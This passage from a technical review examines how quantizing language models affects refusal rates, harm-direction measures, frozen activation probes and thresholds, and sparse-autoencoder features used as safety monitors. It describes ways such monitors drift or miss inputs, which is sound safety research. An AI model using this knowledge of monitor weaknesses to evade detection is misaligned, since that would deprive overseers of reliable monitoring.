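RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

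where each weight is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with lost refusals in the same study. A score below 0.10 means low risk. Of the 45 copies other than baselines, 23 scored below 0.10, and none of the ten cases in the table did. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each copy in turn before fitting the weights. With only ten cases, though, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%.

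Kadadekar warns that the index needs recalibration before anyone uses it with other software. The rescaling alone makes this necessary, because adding one badly damaged copy to the study can lower every other copy's score. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scores 0.43 in Kadadekar's paper but 0.71 in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026). That report also scores the AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 0.08, which would count as low risk even though the copy's refusal rate fell by about 25 points. *Technical Report 163* still lists testing on new model families as future work.

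It's also unclear how much work the screen saves, because it requires answers to harmful requests from both the baseline and the quantized copy, and anyone who has those answers can count the refusals directly.

### The harm direction in the same copies

*Technical Report 146* looks for internal changes that would explain the lost refusals. It is self-published, with no sign of peer review, and some of its statistics don't support its conclusions, but it reports the cosines that Messenger left out.

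Banterhearts compared the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies with their six 16-bit originals, this time without using Ollama for either. At a layer about 65% of the way through each network, it subtracted the mean hidden state for 100 harmless prompts from the mean for 100 harmful ones. The cosine between each copy's difference vector and its original's ranged from 0.980 to 0.999, so every copy would pass AMS's limit of 0.8. The vector's length changed by at most 2.3%.

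Multiplying the cosine by the ratio of the lengths gives the share of the gap between the two groups that remains along the original direction. For the GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, this is 0.980 × 0.985 = 0.965, so a probe frozen along that direction would keep 96.5% of the difference in mean scores, even though this copy's refusal rate fell by 68 points. The probe's false positive rate is unknown because Banterhearts doesn't report the mean or spread of the harmless scores.

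A gap that is 3.5% smaller can't easily explain why refusals fell from 93.6% to 25.5%. If a model refuses whenever some internal margin is above zero, and the margin is normally distributed over prompts, the average margin would have to fall by 2.2 standard deviations to produce that drop. Either refusal depends on much more than this one direction, or something besides the weights changed, such as the prompt format.

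The internal tests may also have used a different prompt format from the refusal tests. On harmful prompts, the 16-bit Llama-3.2-1B gave its most likely first token an average probability of only 29%. This is surprisingly low for a model that refused 93.6% of harmful requests in Ollama, and may mean that the prompts in the internal tests lacked the chat template.

The entropy of the first token also did not predict refusal. It rose slightly in the AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B and fell sharply in the GPTQ copy, yet the refusal rate dropped by over 60 percentage points in both.

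### Errors in "safety neurons"

Banterhearts also measured quantization error in "safety neurons", its name for the 5% of hidden-state coordinates with the largest difference between their harmful and harmless means. It divided the average absolute error of these coordinates by that of the other coordinates. The ratio was above 1 in all 11 copies. The mean ratio was 1.37 for AWQ. For GPTQ it was 1.45 according to the text of Banterhearts, but the values in its table average 1.42.

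These ratios don't show that quantization damages safety in particular. Suppose one coordinate typically has values around 10 and another around 1, and quantization causes a 5% error in each, so the absolute errors are 0.5 and 0.05. The larger coordinate is also likely to have the larger difference between group means, so it could be counted as a safety neuron and show ten times the error of the other, even though the relative errors are equal. Dividing each error by the coordinate's standard deviation would remove this effect. Repeating the test with coordinates that distinguish two harmless topics would show whether the larger errors are specific to safety.

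Banterhearts concludes that the ratio doesn't predict which copies fail (p = 0.98). That value matches a one-sided test of whether the seven AWQ and GPTQ copies in Kadadekar's table had higher ratios than the four Qwen copies. Their ratios were lower, averaging 1.34 compared with 1.50, and a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.07. A bigger problem is that the Qwen copies lost refusals too, so the test compares two groups of copies that failed, and any difference could just be a difference between Qwen and the other models.

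The same problem affects the length of the harm direction, which Banterhearts does consider a sign of vulnerability (p = 0.036). Raw lengths also aren't comparable between models. The direction is about 13 times as long in Qwen2.5-7B as in Llama-3.2-1B, but AMS, which divides by the spread, gives the instruction-tuned versions similar separations of 4.94 and 4.55.

Comparing each measure with the refusal loss itself makes more sense. Calculated from Banterhearts' figures for the 11 copies, the rank correlation between the error ratio and the loss is about −0.1, so the ratio does seem useless as a predictor. For the cosine, the correlation is about −0.55, meaning that copies whose direction changed more tended to lose more refusals. This could easily be chance, because there are so few copies and the software changed between refusal measurements. But it is too early to conclude that the harm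 direction is unrelated to lost refusals.

### Refusals and the attention cache

An internal measure might predict lost refusals better if it targets a specific kind of rounding damage. Research on the attention cache offers a possible example. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The bit width at which refusals began to collapse varied so much between model families that no single setting was safe for all of them.

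*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* attributes such losses to overlap between the channels that carry refusal and those with very large values. The paper bases a 20-prompt test on this overlap to sort models by type of failure. Unlike a cosine between harm directions, the test concerns the channels that the quantizer has to round. It was developed for the cache, so it may not work for quantized weights.

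### Monitoring a copy that refuses less

Someone who deploys a quantized model needs to know that both the harm measure and the refusal rate are stable, because either can change without the other. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests at both 16 and 4 bits, and the model refuses 95% of the remaining ones at 16 bits but only 50% at 4 bits. The share of harmful requests that get past the monitor and receive an answer then rises from 0.5% to 5%. A quantized model may also refuse as reliably as the original while a shift in its activations causes the monitor to raise many more false alarms.

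## Hallucination and harmful-request probes on quantized models

Several studies report that probes work well on quantized models. Whether this should reassure someone with an existing monitor depends on which parts of their monitors the researchers kept from the 16-bit model and which they refitted.

### Three ways to test a probe

| Test on the quantized model | Probe fitted on | Threshold set on | Question it answers |
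| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refitted probe | Quantized model | Quantized model | Do the activations still contain the information? |
| Frozen probe | 16-bit model | None needed for AUC | Does the old probe still rank inputs correctly? |
| Frozen probe and threshold | 16-bit model | 16-bit model | Does the monitor keep its error rates? |

A probe refitted on the quantized model can work where the original probe would fail, for example after a rotation like QuaRot's. Testing the original probe without refitting it reveals that failure, but AUC does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. Someone who downloads a 4-bit copy and attaches an existing monitor keeps both the probe and its threshold, so only the test in the last row measures the error rates they will get.

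Most published tests refit the probe, and AMS does the equivalent by finding a new harm direction for every copy. Duan froze the probes and found that quantization barely changed their AUC. An arXiv search in October 2026 found no study that froze both the probe and the threshold and then counted false alarms on an int8, int4 or GGUF copy, but the search was too brief to rule one out. Shire and Kim froze both but compared model releases and GPUs, not bit widths.

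### Hallucination probes fitted to 4-bit models

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, fitted probes that detect false answers in three instruction-tuned models, all in NF4. The study used 400 items from each of four datasets, about half of them true:

- TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with wrong answers that people often believe;
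- HaluEval, which supplies a passage containing the evidence;
- FEVER, a set of claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes;
- a synthetic set of simple facts, such as capital cities.

Each model read a question followed by a supplied answer instead of writing its own, and Aiersilan saved the hidden state of the answer's last token after every block. Aiersilan then trained a linear probe for each block on 70% of the items and tested it on 20%. The table gives the position of the block with the best probe, along with that probe's accuracy and AUC. Llama and Mistral have 32 blocks and Qwen has 28.

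| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 82.5%, 0.914, block 13 | 80.0%, 0.904, block 16 | 80.8%, 0.915, block 19 |
| HaluEval | 97.9%, 0.998, block 15 | 96.7%, 0.998, block 18 | 97.1%, 0.997, block 19 |
| FEVER | 85.8%, 0.955, block 17 | 90.0%, 0.960, block 14 | 82.1%, 0.921, block 20 |
| Synthetic | 93.3%, 1.00, block 32 | 91.3%, 0.998, block 18 | 96.3%, 1.00, block 17 |

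The probes worked best on blocks in the middle of Llama and Mistral and about two thirds of the way through Qwen. On the synthetic set, Llama's best block was block 32, but many other late blocks did almost as well. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks changed the AUC by at most 0.01.

The synthetic row also shows that a probe's default threshold can be poorly placed even when the model has not changed. Llama's probe ranked the statements almost perfectly, so some threshold would have made almost no errors, but the default of 0.5 misclassified 6.7% of them.

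That row probably overstates how well the probes generalise. Aiersilan built the synthetic set from 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each. That makes 156 statements, so a set of 400 must contain repeats or rewordings. Aiersilan balanced the classes when splitting the data but does not mention keeping statements about the same fact together, so a fact could appear in both the training and test sets. In the other datasets, the true and false answers to a question could also be split between the two sets.

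Aiersilan compared the probes with methods that need no training. Two of them sample several new answers to the question and measure how much the answers, or their hidden states, differ. Their AUCs were between 0.425 and 0.541. But these methods don't use the supplied answer, so they can't distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question, as Aiersilan acknowledges. A third method measures how widely the last token's attention is spread. Its AUC was 0.866 to 0.941 on HaluEval, where the model can attend to the evidence, and at most 0.774 elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the text would have been a more useful baseline, since true and false answers may be worded differently.

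The study has no 16-bit control. Aiersilan concludes that probing "remains effective under quantization" because the AUCs resemble published results for full-precision models, but differences in models and data could hide a considerable loss in probe performance.

*DECK* (2026), which classifies hallucinations by the model's consistency and confidence, does include such a control. It ran the same 500 TriviaQA questions and answers through Llama-3-8B-Instruct in NF4 and in 16 bits, and fitted a separate probe to each version's final layer. The AUC was 0.72 in NF4 (95% interval 0.66–0.79) and 0.74 in 16 bits (0.68–0.80). With only about 250 test answers, the experiment rules out a large drop in AUC but not a drop of several hundredths. The final hidden states of the two versions had an average cosine of 0.98, an angle of about 11.5°. Chen and colleagues found a similar angle, 12.5°, in Qwen3-32B.

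*DECK* also applied the final-layer TriviaQA probes to SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions. Both did no better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.44 in NF4 (4-bit) and 0.43 in 16 bits. Changing the layer in the 16-bit model had a much larger effect, moving the AUC between 0.43 and 0.63. Someone refitting a probe may therefore gain more from testing other layers and datasets than from using a higher-precision version of the model.

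Very easy tests can't show whether quantization does any harm. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses probes to stop language model agents from leaking private data, reports 100% accuracy in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4, 8 and 16 bits. The probe scores could have moved far towards the threshold without causing an error.

### When the precision of a frozen probe doesn't match

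Frozen probes may do worse than Duan's results suggest. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) detect answers that the supplied documents do not support, using a probe much like Shire and Kim's but averaging the hidden states over the answer's tokens instead of the prompt's. During development, they accidentally fitted probes at one numerical precision and ran them at another, and the AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, far more than the median changes in Duan's study.

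Rathmayr and colleagues don't name the two precisions, so this can't count as a measured effect of 4-bit weights. 4-bit loading is a plausible explanation, though, because they used it for some of their other probes' models. A change of hardware is a less likely explanation, because when they recomputed the hidden states on different hardware at the same precision, the new scores had a correlation of 1.00000 with the old ones. They now recommend loading the model at the precision used in training, and did not evaluate their released probes under quantization.

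### Why a frozen probe can survive a rotation

Fine-tuning changes a model more than most quantization does, so it is a useful test of how much change a frozen probe can tolerate. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted harmful-request probes to four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to an instruction-tuned version of its base model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

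The probes used XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt excluded from its training data. The difference between the average unsafe and average safe hidden states rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

The table gives the results for the distilled models. Separation is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Tsatsos calculated it from the AUC. "Share kept" is the old probe's separation divided by the separation of a probe fitted to the distilled model.

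| Base model | Rotation | Cosine of the angle | Share kept | Change in AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |

The distilled models separate the two groups slightly better than their bases do, so the old probe's AUC can rise even though the probe misses some of the available separation. AUC also changes slowly when it is already high. If a new probe reached an AUC of 0.92 and the old one achieved 87% of the new probe's separation, the old one would still have an AUC of about 0.89.

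The cosine column gives the share of a new probe's separation between the groups that the old probe would keep if rotation were the only problem and each group of prompts were normally distributed with equal spread in every direction. Suppose the groups differ on average by (2, 0) in the base model, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and the probe is (1, 0). In the successor, the difference rotates by 30° to (2, 1.15). The old probe uses only the first coordinate, so it still separates the groups by 2. A new probe could use both coordinates and separate them by 2.31, so the old one keeps 87%, the cosine of 30°.

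Real prompts don't vary equally in every direction. If the prompts within each group varied three times as much in the second coordinate, that coordinate would add little. The new probe would reach only 2.04, and the old one would keep 98% of that. The old probes in the table may have kept more than the cosine for a similar reason, or because a new probe fitted to a few hundred prompts doesn't find the best direction. The differences are also uncertain. The 95% intervals for the share kept extend at least 0.11 on either side, the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent excess over the cosine, and Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

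Two probes that point in different directions can give nearly the same scores if they differ only where the inputs barely vary. For example, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.7) are 35° apart. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and the second has 0.05, the second coordinate contributes a standard deviation of only 0.035 to the second probe's scores. Using an old probe on a changed model is often like using a slightly different probe on the original model, so if the two differ only in such low-variance directions, the ranking of prompts barely changes.

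It could still make the threshold wrong. If the second coordinate is close to 3 on every prompt, the second probe scores every prompt about 2.1 higher than the first does.

Quantization could also do more damage in these directions than a comparison between two probes suggests. A coordinate that hardly varies between prompts may still shift under quantization by more than its usual spread, and standardising can give it a large weight on the raw activation. For example, if its standard deviation is 0.01 and the probe's weight after standardising is 0.2, the weight on the raw activation is 20, and a shift of 0.02 changes the score by 0.4.

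This might explain part of the loss that Rathmayr and colleagues saw. Their final probe uses only the 512 directions in which the standardised training activations varied most, which should limit the problem. They added this restriction to prevent overfitting, and nobody seems to have tested whether it makes a probe more robust to quantization.

### What the rotation results imply for quantization

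Tsatsos ran all the 32-billion-parameter models in NF4 and all the others in 16 bits. No model ran at both precisions, so the study does not test the effect of quantization. The 32-billion-parameter results do show that a probe fitted to one NF4 model can work on another with different weights.

Quantization's effect on a probe can be estimated indirectly by comparing the size of its error with the size of changes from training. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their hidden states differed from the base model's by 0.6% to 1.8% in relative distance, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Lin and Sun measured an error of about 1% for Qwen3-8B-Base at Q8_0. If rounding error affects a probe like a training change of the same size, the probe should rank prompts almost exactly the same way on an 8-bit copy of that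 model as on the original. The comparison is much less reassuring for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at Q4_K_M, where the error reached 34%.

The rotation angle is a poor measure of damage. In Tsatsos' study, the largest rotations did not come with the largest changes in AUC. Directions for properties unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so a large angle isn't evidence of damage to safety in particular.

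Cosines between raw activation directions are even harder to interpret, because a few very large coordinates can dominate them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosine between the base and distilled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a stable cosine of about 0.82. If Banterhearts' high cosines for AWQ and GPTQ copies come from raw activations, they may overstate how well quantization preserved the harm direction.

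### A fixed threshold under a stable AUC

Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The threshold was a score of zero, where the logistic regression gives a 50% probability that the prompt is unsafe. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, although the AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042.

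This comparison keeps the probe, threshold and prompts the same while the model changes, and it is missing for quantized copies. As in many of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the ranking held up but the false positive rate rose. We can infer little about quantization from the size of the increase, because distillation is a much larger change than 8-bit rounding and nobody had calibrated the zero threshold to a target rate.

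A threshold can also fail on new text even when the model stays the same, as in Gao's tests. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but with those thresholds the same base models' probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

### Keeping the probe's inputs accurate

A probe that reads block 15 depends only on the embeddings and the first 15 blocks. Quantizing the later blocks can't change the probe's score for a given text, although it can change the text the model generates.

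An informal experiment with a single random seed used this dependence to decide which layers need more bits. The experimenter fitted linear probes for parts of speech, phrases and named entities to every layer of BERT-base, a small text encoder. The probes for phrases and parts of speech were most accurate at layer 4, and those for entities at layer 5. When the experimenter rounded one layer at a time, each probe lost accuracy only if the rounded layer was at or shortly before the layer where that probe was most accurate. Giving the important layers 8 bits and the rest 2 bits, for an average of 5, preserved 99% to 100% of the original accuracy on three new datasets, compared with 16% to 41% when every layer had 5 bits.

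A probe on layer 4 cannot be affected by damage to layer 5, so the finding that later layers are safe to compress is not evidence that the probe located anything. The loss at a uniform 5 bits is also suspiciously large, given how little accuracy Kurt's Q4_K_M file lost. The experiment used one range for each column of weights, so a single outlier could make the whole column inaccurate. The failure may therefore be due more to the rounding method than to how the bits were allocated. A similar test on Qwen2.5-3B showed the same pattern, but all its tasks concerned grammar or names, and none involved a fixed threshold.

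A probe's drift depends on the layers before it, and a monitor's owner can make use of this. GGUF files can mix block types, so the owner could store the first half of a model in Q8_0 and the second half in Q4_K, at an average of about 6.5 bits per weight. A probe in the middle would then drift on a given text only as much as it does in an 8-bit copy.

Probing a separate model can avoid the drift altogether. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe uses activations from a second model, the observer, rather than from the model that wrote the answer. The observer reads the documents, the question and the finished answer. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as observer, the AUC was 0.879 over answers from six models, compared with 0.894 for the 14-billion-parameter version. When they left one answering model out of the probe's training data, the average loss was close to zero, and they put the upper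 bound at about 0.02.

A 3-billion-parameter observer needs only about 6 GB in 16 bits, so a user could run it alongside a much larger 4-bit model and keep the probe at its original precision. Using the larger model's 16-bit original to read the text would give up the memory savings from quantization. The probe's false positive rate could still change if quantization altered the style of the answers. The observer could also detect only properties visible in the text, such as an unsupported claim, and would miss anything that shows up only in the larger model's activations.

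## Sparse-autoencoder features and single neurons after quantization

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has thousands of feature directions, compared with a probe's one, and each feature's output is zero below a cutoff. Quantization can switch a feature on or off while barely changing the hidden state as a whole. Counting active features may not reveal this, because some switch on as others switch off.

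### How a small drift switches a feature off

Researchers train an SAE on the hidden states from one layer of a model. Its encoder turns a hidden state x into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero:

f = σ(W_E x + b_E)

The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as x̂ = W_D f + b_D. The columns of W_D are directions, and together they form the dictionary that the SAE uses to rebuild every hidden state. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, give the usual training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ, which pushes most of them to zero. People label a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and a monitor could then raise an alarm whenever a feature with a label such as "requests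 for malware" is active.

The function σ determines which values become zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes values below a learned cutoff, and TopK zeroes all but the k largest values.

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 100, and quantization adds an error of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.995. If the error points in a random direction, its component along any one feature's encoder direction is typically about 10/√4096, or 0.16. The table shows how a component of this size affects three ReLU features.

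| Feature | Value before σ | Error | New value before σ | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.10 → 0 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.16 | 0.06 | 0 → 0.06 |
| C | 12.00 | −0.16 | 11.84 | 12.00 → 11.84 |

After quantization, feature A switches off, B switches on, and C loses about 1% of its activation, so the number of active features stays at two. JumpReLU makes the change more abrupt. If a feature has a cutoff of 1 and its input falls from 1.10 to 0.94, its activation drops from 1.10 to 0. With TopK, a feature can switch off even if its own value stays the same, because another feature's value rises above it.

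### A fixed dictionary on quantized models

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) measured how well sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features survive when only the model's weights change. (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which tested frozen probes, is a separate paper.) Duan used Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each with a published SAE that was left unchanged. Duan quantized the attention and feed-forward weights to between 8 and 4 bits, using plain rounding with one scale per output channel, and converted them back to floating point. Duan then ran the original and quantized models on the same Wikipedia text, using 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

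For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activations in the two models over all tokens. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "damaged" if it was below 0.5, and was "degraded" in between.

| Bits | Pythia: survived | Damaged | Perplexity | Gemma: survived | Damaged | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.3% | 0% | +1.0% | 99.1% | 0% | +2.6% |
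| 7 | 86.3% | 0% | +2.3% | 81.3% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | 1.0% | +14.7% | 51.3% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 12.6% | +71% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +18% |
| 4 | 14.5% | 37.7% | +371% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +46% |

The share of features that survive depends on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% survive at a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. The measurement is stable. Three random samples of 100,000 tokens gave between 63.0% and 64.4%, and comparing the 16-bit model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature.

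These rates shouldn't be applied to GGUF files of the same nominal width, which use much smaller blocks. Duan's 4-bit rounding multiplied Pythia's perplexity by almost five, which is too much for a format to be useful in practice.

### When perplexity looked fine

Duan's main example is Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improved although 18.7% of the features degraded. The improvement recurred in five different samples of text, so it isn't sampling noise. But the 16-bit model had an extremely poor perplexity of 458.5 in this test. Duan attributes this to cutting the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and repeated the test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity fell to 46.4 at 16 bits, 43.4 at 7 bits and 44.8 at 6 bits, so even the 6-bit model, in which only half of the features survived, had lower perplexity than the 16-bit model.

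A perplexity of 46.4 is still far too high. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, measured 8.73 for the same model on the same dataset. They put a beginning-of-text token at the start of every window, and omitting it could explain the gap. An improvement from 46.4 to 43.4 in a model that should score about 9 is weak evidence of what an ordinary perplexity test would show. Gemma's feature activations may also be unusual if the model was processing the text so badly.

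Pythia provides better evidence. At 7 bits its perplexity rose by only 2.3%, which many people would accept, while 13.7% of its features degraded.

All the Pythia figures above come from an SAE on layer 4. Duan repeated the test with an SAE on layer 2, where 99.95% of the features survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits, compared with 62.4% and 38.0% on layer 4. Nearly all the layer 2 features therefore survived at 5 bits, even though the model's perplexity was 71% higher than the original's. The difference between the layers is larger than the effect of removing two bits, although Duan takes the layer 2 result as a sign that the finding is general. Part of the difference is probably due to error accumulating with depth, and the two SAEs also contain different features.

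### Which features survive

Features with high peak activations mostly survived. Duan divided the features into four equal groups by their highest activation in the 16-bit model. At 6 bits, survival rose from 13% in the lowest group to 96% in the highest for Pythia, and from 5% to 92% for Gemma. A logistic regression on four statistics from the 16-bit model predicted feature survival with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma.

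This would be expected if quantization adds an error of similar size to every feature. If the error is independent of the activation and its standard deviation is r times the activation's own, the correlation is 1/√(1 + r²). A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to r = 0.48, and 0.5 corresponds to r = 1.73. Strong features have a smaller r for the same error. The criterion is also lenient, since a feature can "survive" with an error nearly half as large as its own variation.

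The regression's individual coefficients are much less informative. One of the four predictors, the logarithm of peak over mean activation, is the difference between two of the others, so the regression can divide the effect among these three in many ways. Duan also finds that rare features are no more fragile than common ones after controlling for the other statistics.

Someone choosing SAE features for a monitor could therefore use peak activation in the 16-bit model to avoid the most fragile ones, but they should measure it on text relevant to the monitor. Duan counted only features that were active on more than 0.1% of the Wikipedia tokens. This excluded 83% of Pythia's features and 56% of Gemma's, probably including any feature for malware requests.

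### Correlation and switching

Duan's correlation doesn't measure how often a feature switches on or off. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on ten tokens out of 1,000, 0.1 on another forty, and zero on the rest. If quantization sets the forty weak activations to zero, the correlation is still above 0.999. But the share of tokens on which the feature is active falls from 5% to 1%, so a monitor that flags any activation above zero would flag far fewer tokens.

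Correlation is also unaffected by changes of scale, so a high correlation, like a high AUC, doesn't show that an old threshold still works. If quantization halved a feature's activation on every token, the correlation would be exactly 1, but a monitor with a fixed threshold above zero would miss inputs it used to catch.

### Pruned models

The title of Gupte and colleagues' paper refers to compressed models, but in the July 2025 version they tested only pruning, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the others at full precision. They left quantization to future work, so that version has no results on how SAEs transfer to quantized models.

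Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. On the residual stream of Gemma's layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the hidden states and the new one 88.3%. The gap was larger for the output of the feed-forward block, where the original explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. When they replaced the hidden states with the SAE's reconstruction, the pruned model's loss rose from 3.125 to 3.234 with the original SAE and to 3.297 with the new one, so retraining didn't improve every measure.

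An SAE can often rebuild similar vectors from different features, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the same features are active on the same texts. If a monitor relies on a labelled feature, someone would also have to find and label that feature again after retraining, because SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds learn substantially different features, as Duan notes.

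Pruning and quantization may harm the same features. Duan also pruned both models until their perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit copies, then compared the features that did not survive pruning with those that did not survive quantization. The overlap (features in both sets as a share of those in either) was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 expected for random sets of the same sizes. This shows which features are vulnerable but not how much a given format harms them, and pruning damaged more of Gemma's features than quantization did.

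### Quantization error and random noise

The toy example with features A, B and C treated quantization error as random. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this assumption by comparing the error with Gaussian noise of the same size in each coordinate. In this part of their study, they rounded the hidden states after one block and left the weights unchanged, so the test covers activation quantization rather than weight-only formats. They passed the altered hidden states through SAEs for four model families and measured how much the total feature activation changed. The table gives the median over the families.

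| Bits | Quantization | Noise of equal size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | +0.05% | +0.07% |
| 6 | +0.09% | +0.52% |
| 4 | −2.3% | +2.2% |
| 3 | −4.0% | +2.4% |
| 2 | −4.5% | +2.5% |

At 4 bits and below, quantization lowers feature activations, while noise raises them because activations can't fall below zero. If the noise is equally likely to add or subtract 0.16, a feature at 0.10 rises to an average of 0.13, and an inactive feature with a pre-activation of −0.10 rises from 0 to an average of 0.03. A feature at 12 still averages 12.

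Quantization lowers these feature activations because it rounds values within a small range around zero, called the deadzone, to zero. The earlier input (10, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) became (10, 0, 0, 0), so a feature that adds up the last three coordinates would fall from 1.0 to zero. The deadzone shrinks all the small coordinates at once, so their errors add up. If each error kept its size but had a random sign, every small coordinate would become either zero or twice its original value, and their sum would still average 1.0.

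With a fixed cutoff on a feature, a monitor would tend to raise more alarms under noise and fewer under 4-bit rounding, even though the two errors are equally large. But these figures are totals over all features, and any single feature could move either way.

The pattern of signs in the rounding errors also affects the model's own accuracy. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested whether models could copy the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. Models rounded to 3 bits kept 0.1% of their accuracy on this task. They kept 68% with Gaussian noise of the same size, and 70% when the real errors were given random signs. Centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between hidden states, was a poor guide to damage. In 51% of 1,080 comparisons between rounding and noise, the more harmful of the two scored higher.

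Rotation makes the quantization error more like noise. Without it, 4-bit rounding set 93% to 98% of the inputs to the last feed-forward matrix to zero, and those inputs held 19% to 31% of the total squared activation. After a full Hadamard rotation, rounding set about a fifth of the values to zero, and they held only 0.5%. Across five models, noise of equal size then did 81% to 121% as much damage to the copying task as the actual rounding error. The downward shift in features should therefore be smaller in rotated models if the hidden states are rotated back before they are passed to the SAE.

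Even then, quantization error and Gaussian noise aren't interchangeable. On Llama-3.2-3B with rotation, they gave nearly the same perplexity, 8.84 and 8.94. But of the 777 factual questions the original model answered correctly, it got 227 wrong with quantization and 506 wrong with noise. Randomising the signs of the quantization error only raised the 227 to 242, so in this case the difference came from how the error was spread over coordinates, not from its signs.

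At 8 bits, the lowest precision llama.cpp uses for activations by default, rounding and noise affected features almost equally, so the deadzone is a minor concern for most GGUF users. The 4-bit activation formats are riskier, although the small blocks in NVFP4 and MXFP4 should make the deadzone narrower than it was with Sathyanarayanan and Xu's single scale per token.

### Counts of silent and important neurons

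A neuron is a single output of the activation function in a feed-forward block. Singh and Sajjad counted "dead" neurons in the first, middle and last blocks of six models loaded in 16, 8 and 4 bits with bitsandbytes. In OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, a neuron was dead if its output was zero on every text in the dataset. In the other models, it was dead if its output stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 on every text.

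The number of dead neurons hardly changed with quantization, but it was small in most cases. Phi-2 had about 21.5% dead neurons in its first block at every precision, close to OPT's 23.4%. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and the two Qwen models had at most 0.05% in any block. The one notable change was in OPT's middle block, where dead neurons rose from 0.24% at 16 bits to 0.35% at 4 bits, or from about 39 to 57 of the block's 16,384 neurons.

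The count of dead neurons can stay stable even if almost any number of individual neurons changed. If 23.4% of a block's neurons are dead in each copy, they could be the same neurons or entirely different ones. They are probably mostly the same, since a neuron that stays inactive on thousands of texts tends to be far from its cutoff, but Singh and Sajjad report only the counts. The count also leaves out every neuron that is active on at least one text, so such a neuron could respond to completely different texts after quantization without changing the count.

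An SAE with TopK fixes the number of active features per token, so that number would stay the same even if quantization replaced every active feature. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's SAEs for Pythia, for example, always have exactly 64 active features per token.

Singh and Sajjad did find changes in individual neurons in their other counts. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and counted a neuron as salient if, for at least one answer, its contribution was more than 80% of the largest in its layer.

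| Model | Precision | First block | Middle block | Last block | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 16-bit | 66 | 1,198 | 16 | 1,280 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8-bit | 52 | 1,209 | 18 | 1,279 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4-bit | 39 | 1,334 | 20 | 1,393 |
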